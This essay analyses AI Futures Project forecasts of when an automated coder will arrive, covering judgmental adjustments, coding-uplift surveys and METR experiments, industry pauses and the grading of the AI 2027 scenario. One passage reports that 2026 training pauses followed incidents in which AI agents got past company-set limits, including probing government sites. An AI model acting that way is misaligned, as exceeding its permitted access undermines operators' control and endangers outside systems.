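Subtracting ten points also has a much larger effect on the late part of the distribution. The chance of no automated coder by January 2035 doubled, from about 10% to 20%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the resulting all-things-considered forecasts:

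| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree about the earliest dates but differ widely about the latest. Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers little more than three years, Halstead's covers 23 and Lifland's about 43. All three knew of the same omissions from the model. Kokotajlo treated agreement between methods as a reason to narrow the forecast, while Halstead and Lifland treated the omissions as a reason to widen it.

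### Why the medians stayed apart

In an AI Futures Project post about the differences between the forecasters, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues guessed that the biggest difference outside the model's parameters was "vibes". Kokotajlo found it intuitive that progress in coding agents would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the colleague's intuition was that it would take longer. This account of a judgmental adjustment is unusually frank, but it gives outsiders nothing to evaluate.

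A commenter on the August post, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged even though the milestones were getting closer. Lifland replied that the ratio between two forecasters' expected waits is a poor measure of disagreement, because medians one day and ten days away would mean nearly the same thing in practice. But he agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning, since the absolute gap had stayed about the same. Another team member wrote that it was causing them increasing angst.

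The published medians for the automated coder show the same pattern. In December 2025 they were roughly two and a half years apart, and Lifland's was about 1.7 times as far away as Kokotajlo's. By August 2026, after eight months of work on the same model, they were just over two years apart, and Lifland's was about 2.7 times as far away.

Another commenter preferred a forecasting group to have varied views without pressure to conform, and suggested looking harder at individual forecasters only if one of them did much better on predictions that had already come due. That is a sensible reason to leave the gap open, since an agreed number could hide the disagreement. But the date a reader takes from the project then depends largely on which member the reader trusts.

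### Adjustments towards speed

All three forecasters shortened the model's estimate of the period after the automated coder. In December, Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

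The change from 43% to 60% is the largest published adjustment in percentage points. If doubt about the model explains all of it, Lifland's trust in the model's takeoff forecast can be at most 70% under the formula of Ord and colleagues. Kokotajlo also trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder, because researchers have studied takeoff so little. He shifted some probability from slow to fast takeoffs and described the result as a quick distribution that he had "just eyeballed".

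Lifland lengthened one part of the forecast to account for unknown mistakes but shortened the next part, takeoff. He explained that he expected unknown mistakes to make takeoff slower too, but judged that the omitted automation of hardware and the economy outweighed them. The direction of the takeoff adjustment therefore depends on the relative size of these two effects, and he did not give a separate size for either.

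In August, Halstead addressed the same concern with a procedure that readers could repeat. To account for omitted hardware automation, he randomly capped the takeoff length in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal chances of each. To allow for bottlenecks that a mathematical model might miss, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months. He defined the end of takeoff as the arrival of an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls a Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

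Halstead's cap reduces the chance of a long takeoff by less than his argument for it suggests. He wrote that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Under his rule, however, half of all simulations with a takeoff longer than five years would still have one after the adjustment, because half of them draw either a ten-year limit or no limit. If the model gave such takeoffs a 40% chance, the adjusted forecast would still give them 20%. Readers can see this difference only because he published the rule.

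He then reweighted the simulations to match his adjusted forecast for the automated coder. With the probabilities he gave, simulations that reach the milestone before January 2030 get about 0.86 times their original weight, those that reach it in the five years after that keep their weight, and those that reach it later get double. This method preserves the model's link between early arrival and fast takeoff. Kokotajlo had doubted that link in December because he suspected that a late automated coder might bring an extremely fast takeoff, since companies would have accumulated so much compute by then.

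### The November 2026 surprise

Less than three months after the August post, METR published an estimate that contradicted the model. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, as measured by well-specified tests, its AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

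Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted the finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also now gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

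One adjustment kept the August model and its parameter distributions but used only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027, about three months after publication. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

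Filtering is an orderly way to use new evidence, but it keeps the model's structure and relies on simulations that were rare under the model. A result that was very unlikely under a model should also reduce trust in it. To take invented figures, suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and the observation had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Updating by Bayes' rule cuts that confidence to about 44%. The forecasters looked for faults in the model, but their analysis was highly preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

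The surprise also affects the case for Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments, which both counted unknown mistakes as a reason for later dates. Most of the mistakes the team had found by August supported them, as did most of the corrections to the 2025 model, but this much larger discrepancy pointed towards earlier dates. Always lengthening the forecast to allow for unknown mistakes requires some evidence that mistakes tend to make models' dates too early, and this one group's record is now mixed. Kokotajlo's wider tails in December allowed for errors in either direction, but he had narrowed them by August.

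METR's estimate concerns the pace of progress, not the date of a milestone, and it is uncertain. Its researchers would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that one sceptic thought the report was "missing too much". Choosing 1.7 as the value to filter on was therefore a judgment, and it had a large effect.

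Other observers adjusted the forecasts in different directions. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought many people were only then making changes they should have made months earlier. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that internal data from OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was growing. His evidence does not directly contradict METR's, because the two come from different companies.

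### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

The August post also changed what was being forecast. The forecasts now assumed that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Members of the AI Futures Project had previously treated such slowdowns inconsistently, and admitted that they had not thought much about the matter. They edited their supplementary material to match the new condition.

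The forecasters argued that a forecast assuming no slowdown is more informative than one that estimates how likely various levels of slowdown are. There is a good case for this view. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what would happen if it did not, and it cannot learn this from a forecast that already includes its decision. The forecasters also have no special ability to predict legislation or wars, and leaving these out keeps their errors about politics from affecting their forecasts of technology.

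The main drawback is that the project's label for these forecasts, "all-things-considered", is now misleading, because they exclude the possibility of a policy slowdown, which could outweigh every other consideration. Forecasts from before and after August are also harder to compare. If Lifland's December forecast included some allowance for a policy slowdown, part of his move from mid-2032 to January 2030 reflects a change in what he was forecasting. That part is probably small, since his main reasons in December did not include policy, but the post does not identify which forecasters had made the allowance.

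The condition is also hard to apply literally. OpenAI was holding back some of its training in the month the project published the condition, so progress was already slower than was technically feasible. The November forecasts have a looser condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a two-week pause would presumably satisfy. But this wording covers only deliberate slowdowns, and does not make clear how the forecasts treat a war that destroys chip factories. The earlier wording has a similar gap, because a chip shortage might count as a limit on what is feasible.

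Lifland and colleagues also urged an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the condition of their forecast won't be met, and nobody will be able to score the forecast. The most important conditional forecasts may therefore never be scored, though that is no reason to avoid making them.

### Epoch AI's disclaimer

In 2023, Epoch AI published the output of its Direct Approach model and warned readers not to take it as the authors' all-things-considered view. The model estimates how much training compute an AI would need before human judges could no longer easily tell its scientific writing from an expert's, then projects when someone could afford that much. It gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its median was 2029, its 10th percentile 2025 and its 90th percentile 2084.

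The disclaimer applies to the output, but several of the inputs were already matters of judgment. The method gives an upper bound on the compute requirement, because someone might find an approach that needs less compute than imitating human writing. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that requirement would be met two years earlier.

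The model also lowered its estimate of algorithmic progress, much as Cotra had done. It started from a measured rate for computer vision of about 2.5x a year, expressed this in orders of magnitude, and multiplied it by a number from an internal poll that represented how quickly the gains would carry over to potentially transformative models. This multiplier has a median of about two-thirds in the published specification, which reduces the rate to roughly 1.8x a year. The rate for language models was later measured at 3.0x, so the adjustment appears to have been in the wrong direction, as Cotra's was.

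Until January 2024, Epoch AI presented its distribution scaled so that the probabilities up to 2100 added up to 100%, which assumes that transformative AI arrives this century. Applying that scaling to the final figures would raise the chance by 2030 from 57% to 63%.

The authors' written summary is much more cautious than their numbers. The median was only six years away, but they took the output to mean that current trends, if they continued, would probably lead to AI with dramatic effects "within several decades". Readers can infer that the authors wanted a later or wider forecast, but not how much later or wider. The only other clue is their remark that models of this kind can overstate the probability of very long timelines.

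Publishing a model's output with a disclaimer, and no adjusted date, prevents authors from shifting the date towards their preferences, but it leaves readers to make any adjustments themselves. The AI Futures Project's forecasters instead each give a date that readers can compare with the model's, and reasons that readers can reject individually. Readers of the Direct Approach can still make some corrections. Since transformative AI did not arrive by the end of 2025, they can remove the 10% probability that the model gave to dates up to then and rescale the rest, which reduces the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to about 52%.

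### What readers must now supply

The August and November forecasts assume no slowdown. To predict what will actually happen, a reader also needs the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for that case. The reader can then combine the two forecasts in the same way as those for a sound and an unsound model.

The only direct experience of AI companies deliberately slowing their most advanced work comes from 2026. OpenAI (2026), in *Path to Astra*, reported pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks that summer. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026),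 in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that training would resume only once the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

Pauses that last a few weeks barely change the forecasts. If the leading company stopped all progress for two weeks in every quarter until the automated coder arrived, Lifland's 41-month wait from August 2026 would grow by about seven months, and Kokotajlo's 15-month wait by less than three. The summer's pauses would cause less delay than this because they stopped only part of the companies' work. A pause at one company would also matter less if a close competitor carried on.

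A multi-year, industry-wide halt would matter much more, and it has no precedent. Laplace's rule can still estimate its probability, but the estimate depends on where the count begins. Counting from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, gives four years without such a halt and a 38% chance of one in the next three years. Counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives 15 years without one and a 16% chance over the same period. Neither starting point is clearly better, and conditions in 2026 are unlike those in most of the earlier years.

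Halstead's forecast gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and these figures lower it by widely varying amounts. If there is a 16% chance of a halt, and a 40% chance that the milestone arrives on time despite one, the forecast falls to 57%. If those chances are 38% and 10%, it falls to 41%. The adjustment that the project now leaves to readers could therefore be nearly twice the ten points that Halstead took off for everything else.

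A single survival factor for all years would also be wrong. The 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits that companies had set, and more capable agents are likely to cause more serious incidents, so a slowdown is most likely in the worlds where the model predicts early arrival. If so, the adjustment should take more probability from the next few years than from later ones, which would move Kokotajlo's forecast further than Lifland's.

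## Discounting benchmark and survey evidence before it enters a model

In August 2026, Kokotajlo published a one-month adjustment to the model's output. Before the model ran, he had halved a survey figure and slowed a growth rate, which together moved the date by about a year. He gave reasons for both changes, but a reader can't see them by comparing the model's output with his final forecast.

### Measurements of coding uplift

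Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of its technical staff in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff compared their productivity with the model to working without AI, and the geometric mean, an average suited to ratios, was about 4x. Anthropic cautioned that faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, and estimated the gain in its overall progress at less than 2x.

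In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research complained that almost nothing was public about how Anthropic ran the survey. The result depends heavily on the question asked. Staff might have estimated how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which tends to give a high figure because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quicker to do. A stricter question is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. On that measure, Greenblatt guessed 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for research engineering. If the true figure were 4x, he wrote, his median estimate of the time until an automated coder would fall from four years to about 1.3.

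A controlled experiment gave much lower figures. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Ten of them had taken part in a round in early 2025, when AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new round, which began in August 2025, those ten needed 18% less time with AI and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result excludes zero effect.

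METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record their time.

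Self-reports tend to err in the opposite direction. In the early 2025 round, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

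*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), another METR analysis, supports the same conclusion. It estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven staff members on tasks they did with a coding agent, and treated those figures as a soft upper limit on their true uplift.

If Anthropic's staff meant speed, and the ratio of value to speed was the same as in METR's survey, their 4x would correspond to a gain in value of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x.

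### Kokotajlo's two discounts

Kokotajlo entered 2x as the present uplift. According to the AI Futures Project, he treated METR's 1.04x as something like a lower bound because of the selection effects, and weighed it against Anthropic's 4x and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. He reasoned that the uplift for coding alone would be higher than 1.7x. His 2x is close to what METR's survey suggests, although nobody else could reproduce how he weighed the estimates.

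His other discount concerns growth. The project's simplest model extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, by assuming it doubles at a fixed interval. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months.

Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, so the forecasters did not use this figure. They instead dated the model to when the trend would have produced such a model, which spread the same growth over about a year and lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The "survey trend" therefore already contains a judgment. It also combines data from two different groups, because the September figure is a median for people among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent.

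Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time for uplift again, to five months. He granted that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but pointed out that this would not produce a false trend unless the overestimate had grown. He chose five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift doubled more slowly.

A better argument would have been that the overestimate grew, as it did if the September survey was accurate and the true figure in April was 2x. Uplift minus 1 would then have doubled only twice in the adjusted year, or about once every six months. A five-month doubling time would fit if the overestimate grew by less.

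### What the discounts are worth

The simple model needs one more number, the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, which Kokotajlo set at 20x. The wait is then

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

With 2x today and a five-month doubling time, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. With 4x today and a 3.5-month doubling time, it gives 3.5 × log₂(19/3), or about 9 months. The table applies the formula to the other estimates.

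| Uplift today | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Months, doubling every 3.5 months | Months, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR experiment, newcomers) | 8.9 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2x (METR experiment, returning developers) | 6.6 | 23 | 33 |
| 1.75x (Greenblatt, research engineering) | 4.7 | 16 | 23 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 2.7 | 9 | 13 |

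Halving the present uplift adds between five and eight months, and lengthening the doubling time accounts for the rest of the one-year difference. The calendar dates are further apart because the 4x figure is for April and Kokotajlo's 2x figure is for August. The undiscounted figures reach 20x in January 2027, and his reach it in May 2028.

Some discount was clearly necessary. With the unadjusted two-month doubling time, the survey figures implied that the automated coder would arrive in September 2026, but no company reported having one by then.

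The table also shows a weakness of extrapolating uplift minus 1. The results for METR's two groups of developers, 1.04x and 1.2x, are statistically indistinguishable, but at a five-month doubling time they lead to dates almost a year apart. The model is most sensitive to errors in the measured starting value when uplift is close to 1.

The 20x figure is also a judgment. With median inputs, the full AI Futures Model implies 32x at the milestone, but the forecasters lowered this because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI on tasks that people do more efficiently. The change makes the date only about three and a half months earlier.

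A commenter on the August post questioned whether any such number could work, because a tool can multiply programmers' output many times over and still produce nothing without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift indicates how close AI is to doing all of it. The commenter answered that a programmer handing AI a planned component is different from a manager asking it for a finished system. The best coders might pass 32x before any manager could do without them. A company could then reach the required uplift and still need its engineers, and the model's date would be too early.

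The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI speeds up research. A reader quoted the AI Futures Project's website as giving October 2027 for Kokotajlo's version of the uplift method, about seven months before the simple formula's date.

### A discount written out step by step

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from a count of code instead of a survey. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Since coding is only part of research, Kwa used a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

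researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8x. It stays between about 2.75x and 2.9x across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other work. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write longer code for the same function. An earlier METR experiment loosely suggests it writes 1.83 times as much, which would cut the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

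This discount, from 8x to 2.5x, is larger than Kokotajlo's, but readers can undo each step. They can also see that the result depends most on the share of time spent coding. Kwa used one half because that was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. A share of 0.3 gives 1.9x and a share of 0.7 gives 4.3x.

Kwa's 2.5x covers all of a researcher's work, but the three-parameter model takes the speed-up on coding alone. In the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, that speed-up is the full 8x, or 4.4x after correcting for longer code. With a five-month doubling time, the model puts the automated coder about 7 months away at 8x and about 12 months away at 4.4x. On this evidence, Kokotajlo's 2x looks conservative.

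The 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's November 2026 estimate allows only a loose check of Kokotajlo's discount to the survey, because METR's range for the speed-up was very wide. Redwood Research published a formula by Greenblatt in which research speed grows with labour uplift to the power 0.55, and research provides about two-thirds of AI progress. Under this formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires a labour uplift of about 2.6x if it applies to research alone, and about 3.7x if it applies to all AI progress. Kokotajlo's discounted inputs imply a coding uplift of 2.5x by mid-November, whereas the undiscounted inputs imply about 13x. He was therefore right to discount the survey, although he may have discounted it too much, because uplift is probably higher on coding than on research labour as a whole.

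### The time horizon that counts as an automated coder

The original version of the AI Futures Model used the required time horizon instead of uplift, and forecasters disagreed widely about that requirement. In December 2025 Lifland's median was 125 years, which the website rounded to 130. Kokotajlo's was three years of work at 80% reliability, which he cut to one year in April 2026. The table shows how much each requirement changes the date, compared with a one-year requirement. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four months, from an invented starting horizon of one hour, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

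| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 months earlier | 20 months earlier | 6 months earlier |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | no change | no change | no change |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, December 2025) | 6 months later | 9 months later | 2 months later |
| 125 years (Lifland) | 28 months later | 38 months later | 7 months later |

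If the doubling time is constant, the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's time horizon requirements shifts the forecast by more than two years. In the uplift model, raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the forecast by less than four months. The forecasters gave this as a reason for preferring the uplift model, since they are much less uncertain about the uplift an automated coder needs than about the time horizon it needs.

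The strongest reason to require a long time horizon is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR acknowledges that benchmarks may cover only a narrow set of easily graded tasks and may overstate what AI can do in practice. An AI that can complete a tidy one-year task may fail at a messy task of the same length, so a forecaster can require a longer horizon to compensate.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's December post argued that a required horizon of 125 years exceeds what any human engineer achieves, since an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software has a maximum horizon of ten years. The commenter thought that one month at 80% reliability might be enough, because an AI would finish such a task in minutes.

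Another reader asked about scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its memory. METR's original measurements used a basic scaffold. A better one would let the same AI handle longer tasks, so the forecast could require a lower horizon on METR's scale. A member of the project replied that METR had since tested other scaffolds and was more confident in its results. He agreed that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable, and said he had left the effect out because it seemed too small to be worth estimating. The omission made the forecast dates later, and the project disclosed it only in reply to the reader's question.

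The performance of Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, moved Kokotajlo's forecast earlier in three ways. The AI Futures Project gave "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason for his cut from three years to one. In the same update, the model's measured time horizon entered the data, and Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had continued the fast trend.

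Cutting the requirement is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful in real work than its time horizon suggested, since that would be evidence about the requirement. If it was impressive only because its time horizon was long, the cut counted the time horizon twice. The published reason does not make clear which was the case.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt argued in 2026 that an AI no longer has a single time horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and that need few new ideas, from the rest. On the easy-to-check tasks, an AI can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes, so a poor decision seldom ruins the result. He estimated that AI's time horizon at 50% reliability was about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's suite; he had earlier expected it to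 be 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated that it was two to three times shorter than on METR's suite.

The same AI's time horizon can therefore vary by a factor of 40 to 60, depending on the tasks. That is between five and six doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes four months. A forecaster who judges by the most striking demonstrations needs to discount them by about two years before applying them to ordinary work at an AI company. METR's figures need a discount of only four to six months.

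In his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, using a scaffold he wrote. But on a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas. He thought little current AI research consisted of easy-to-check tasks that needed few ideas.

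The required success rate matters as much as the type of task. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on the easy-to-check tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A requirement stated in years therefore means little without a success rate. Kokotajlo used 80%, which lies between Greenblatt's two rates.

Greenblatt still raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little below 30%. This was a much smaller increase than the demonstrations alone might suggest.

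### Choosing inputs without looking at the answer

Because so many inputs need judgment, the order in which forecasters choose them matters. The August forecasters tried to set their inputs without looking at the results, though Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model.

The exception may also have affected Kokotajlo's forecast, because he partly deferred to Lifland's impression when he chose a five-month doubling time. If Lifland formed that impression after seeing the model's dates, Kokotajlo's inputs also included a number chosen with knowledge of those dates. The post does not give the order of events.

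Setting parameters without looking at the model's output is also a weak safeguard when the calculation is this simple. A forecaster who knows that going from 2x to 20x takes a little over three doublings can estimate the date without running the model. Kokotajlo said that he had not done the arithmetic and had only guessed the parameters. Nobody can check this, but he could have made it checkable by publishing his inputs before anyone ran the model.

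In April, before the uplift method existed, a member of the AI Futures Project commented on the project's update that a solid trend in uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend". The preference for uplift was therefore not invented afterwards to justify a convenient date, although the comment did not specify any numbers.

### Agreement between the three methods

Kokotajlo became more confident because the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods agreed, but that agreement depends on his discounts. With the undiscounted survey figures, the simple uplift model gives early 2027. If he had kept his earlier three-year requirement, the time-horizon method would have given a date up to six months later than it did.

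The revenue method involves similar guesses. The forecasters lowered the growth rate, so each further tenfold rise in revenue takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would earn when it reached the milestone. Commenters objected that revenue could rise through wider adoption or generous financing without AI becoming more capable, or that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved.

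The three methods share a projection of effective compute and draw on overlapping evidence. The growth rate for uplift comes from Anthropic's staff, the growth rate for revenue comes from its sales, and the required time horizon was changed in response to one of its models.

Averaging several methods reduces their separate errors but not an error they all share. Suppose each of three methods has its own independent error, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 12 months. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 7 months. If the methods also share an error of the same size, the typical error of one method is about 17 months, and averaging all three reduces it only to about 14. Agreement between the methods is evidence that their separate errors are small, but it is not evidence about the size of the shared error.

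METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also suggests that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle how fast the trend accelerates, and that even rough estimates of uplift could make the range of dates much narrower. Kokotajlo's uplift method alone still gave an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. Combining it with the other two methods did not protect the forecast from the surprise of November 2026.

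## Correcting a forecast by its own record

When Kokotajlo moved his August 2026 median one month earlier, he relied on a comparison between the *AI 2027* scenario and events since its publication. In this method, the forecaster starts with a detailed, dated scenario, later estimates how fast events are moving relative to it, and stretches or shrinks the remaining timeline to match. The size of the adjustment comes from data, although the forecaster still chooses which data to use.

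### How the forecasters graded the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with events and estimated a pace multiplier for each, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The leading company's valuation shows roughly how this works. The scenario put it at $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives 0.42, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted.

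Other predictions fared very differently:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. The possible exception was the largest training run, which the forecasters thought had not grown much since February 2025, though they were very unsure.
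- They judged that AI's speed-up of software research was well behind.

The forecasters then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave a pace of about 65%. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as coding agents that take instructions and work alone for long stretches. One prediction that missed was that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, when the real lead seemed to be two months at most. The multiplier does not include these qualitative judgments.

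In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This time it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old, and it left out the compute budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. It also estimated the speed-up of software research separately for public and internal models, after previously grading a single estimate against both predictions. Dropping the SWE-bench result probably raised the estimated pace, while dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, probably lowered it. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the changed list of predictions rather than faster progress.

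### From a pace to a date

The conversion is one line of arithmetic:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The forecasters used 2025.25 (1 April 2025) as the start, two days before they published the scenario, and the beginning of 2027 as the date for the automated coder. At a pace of 75%, the formula gives the mid-2027 date behind Kokotajlo's one-month shift. At 60%, the 1.75 years between those dates become 2.92, and the milestone falls in early March 2028, which matches the published "early 2028". But 60% is below the range of 70% to 90% that the forecasters had just reported. That range puts the milestone between March 2027 (at 90%) and October 2027 (at 70%).

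Counting from mid-2025, when the story opens, moves the 75% result only one month earlier. The choice of milestone matters more, because the scenario gives a date for a superhuman coder, March 2027, but none for an automated coder. An automated coder is the easier milestone, so the beginning of 2027 is a reasonable guess for it, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* Lifland describes the AIs of early 2027 as approaching full automation of coding. Using March instead would move the 75% result to November 2027 and the 60% result to mid-2028.

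The rescaled date is also the same kind of estimate as the original, so a rescaled most likely year is still a most likely year and not a median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in a note added to *AI 2027* after publication that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A pace below 100% therefore does not show that those medians were too early. Lifland's 2025 median for the superhuman coder was 2030, about five years after publication, while the scenario reached that milestone in about two. If progress ran at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, his median implied a pace of roughly 40%. At 65%, progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland had forecast. This comparison is rough, because he expected progress to start fast and slow down later.

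Anyone can apply the same correction to other people's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule for the leaders is that whatever they expect in six months takes six to 18, so progress runs at 33% to 100% of the pace they forecast.

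### How the choice of metrics moves the multiplier

The next table puts figures from the February grading into the conversion formula, with the forecasters' start date and milestone.

| Metric or average | Pace | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software research | 17% | July 2035 |
| Valuation | 44% | March 2029 |
| Average of the categories (the headline figure) | 65% | December 2027 |
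| Time horizon, against the graph first published | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Revenue and valuation averaged | 80% | June 2027 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |
| Time horizon, against the 2025 model | 104% | December 2026 |

Averaging by category instead of by prediction delays the date by four to seven months. The forecasters preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. They think most of the uncertainty about timelines lies in what a given amount of compute can achieve, which they can track more directly. Their reason is good, and the choice made their own scenario look worse.

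The two rows for time horizons differ because the forecasters compared the same measurements with both the mistaken curve from 2025 and a corrected one.

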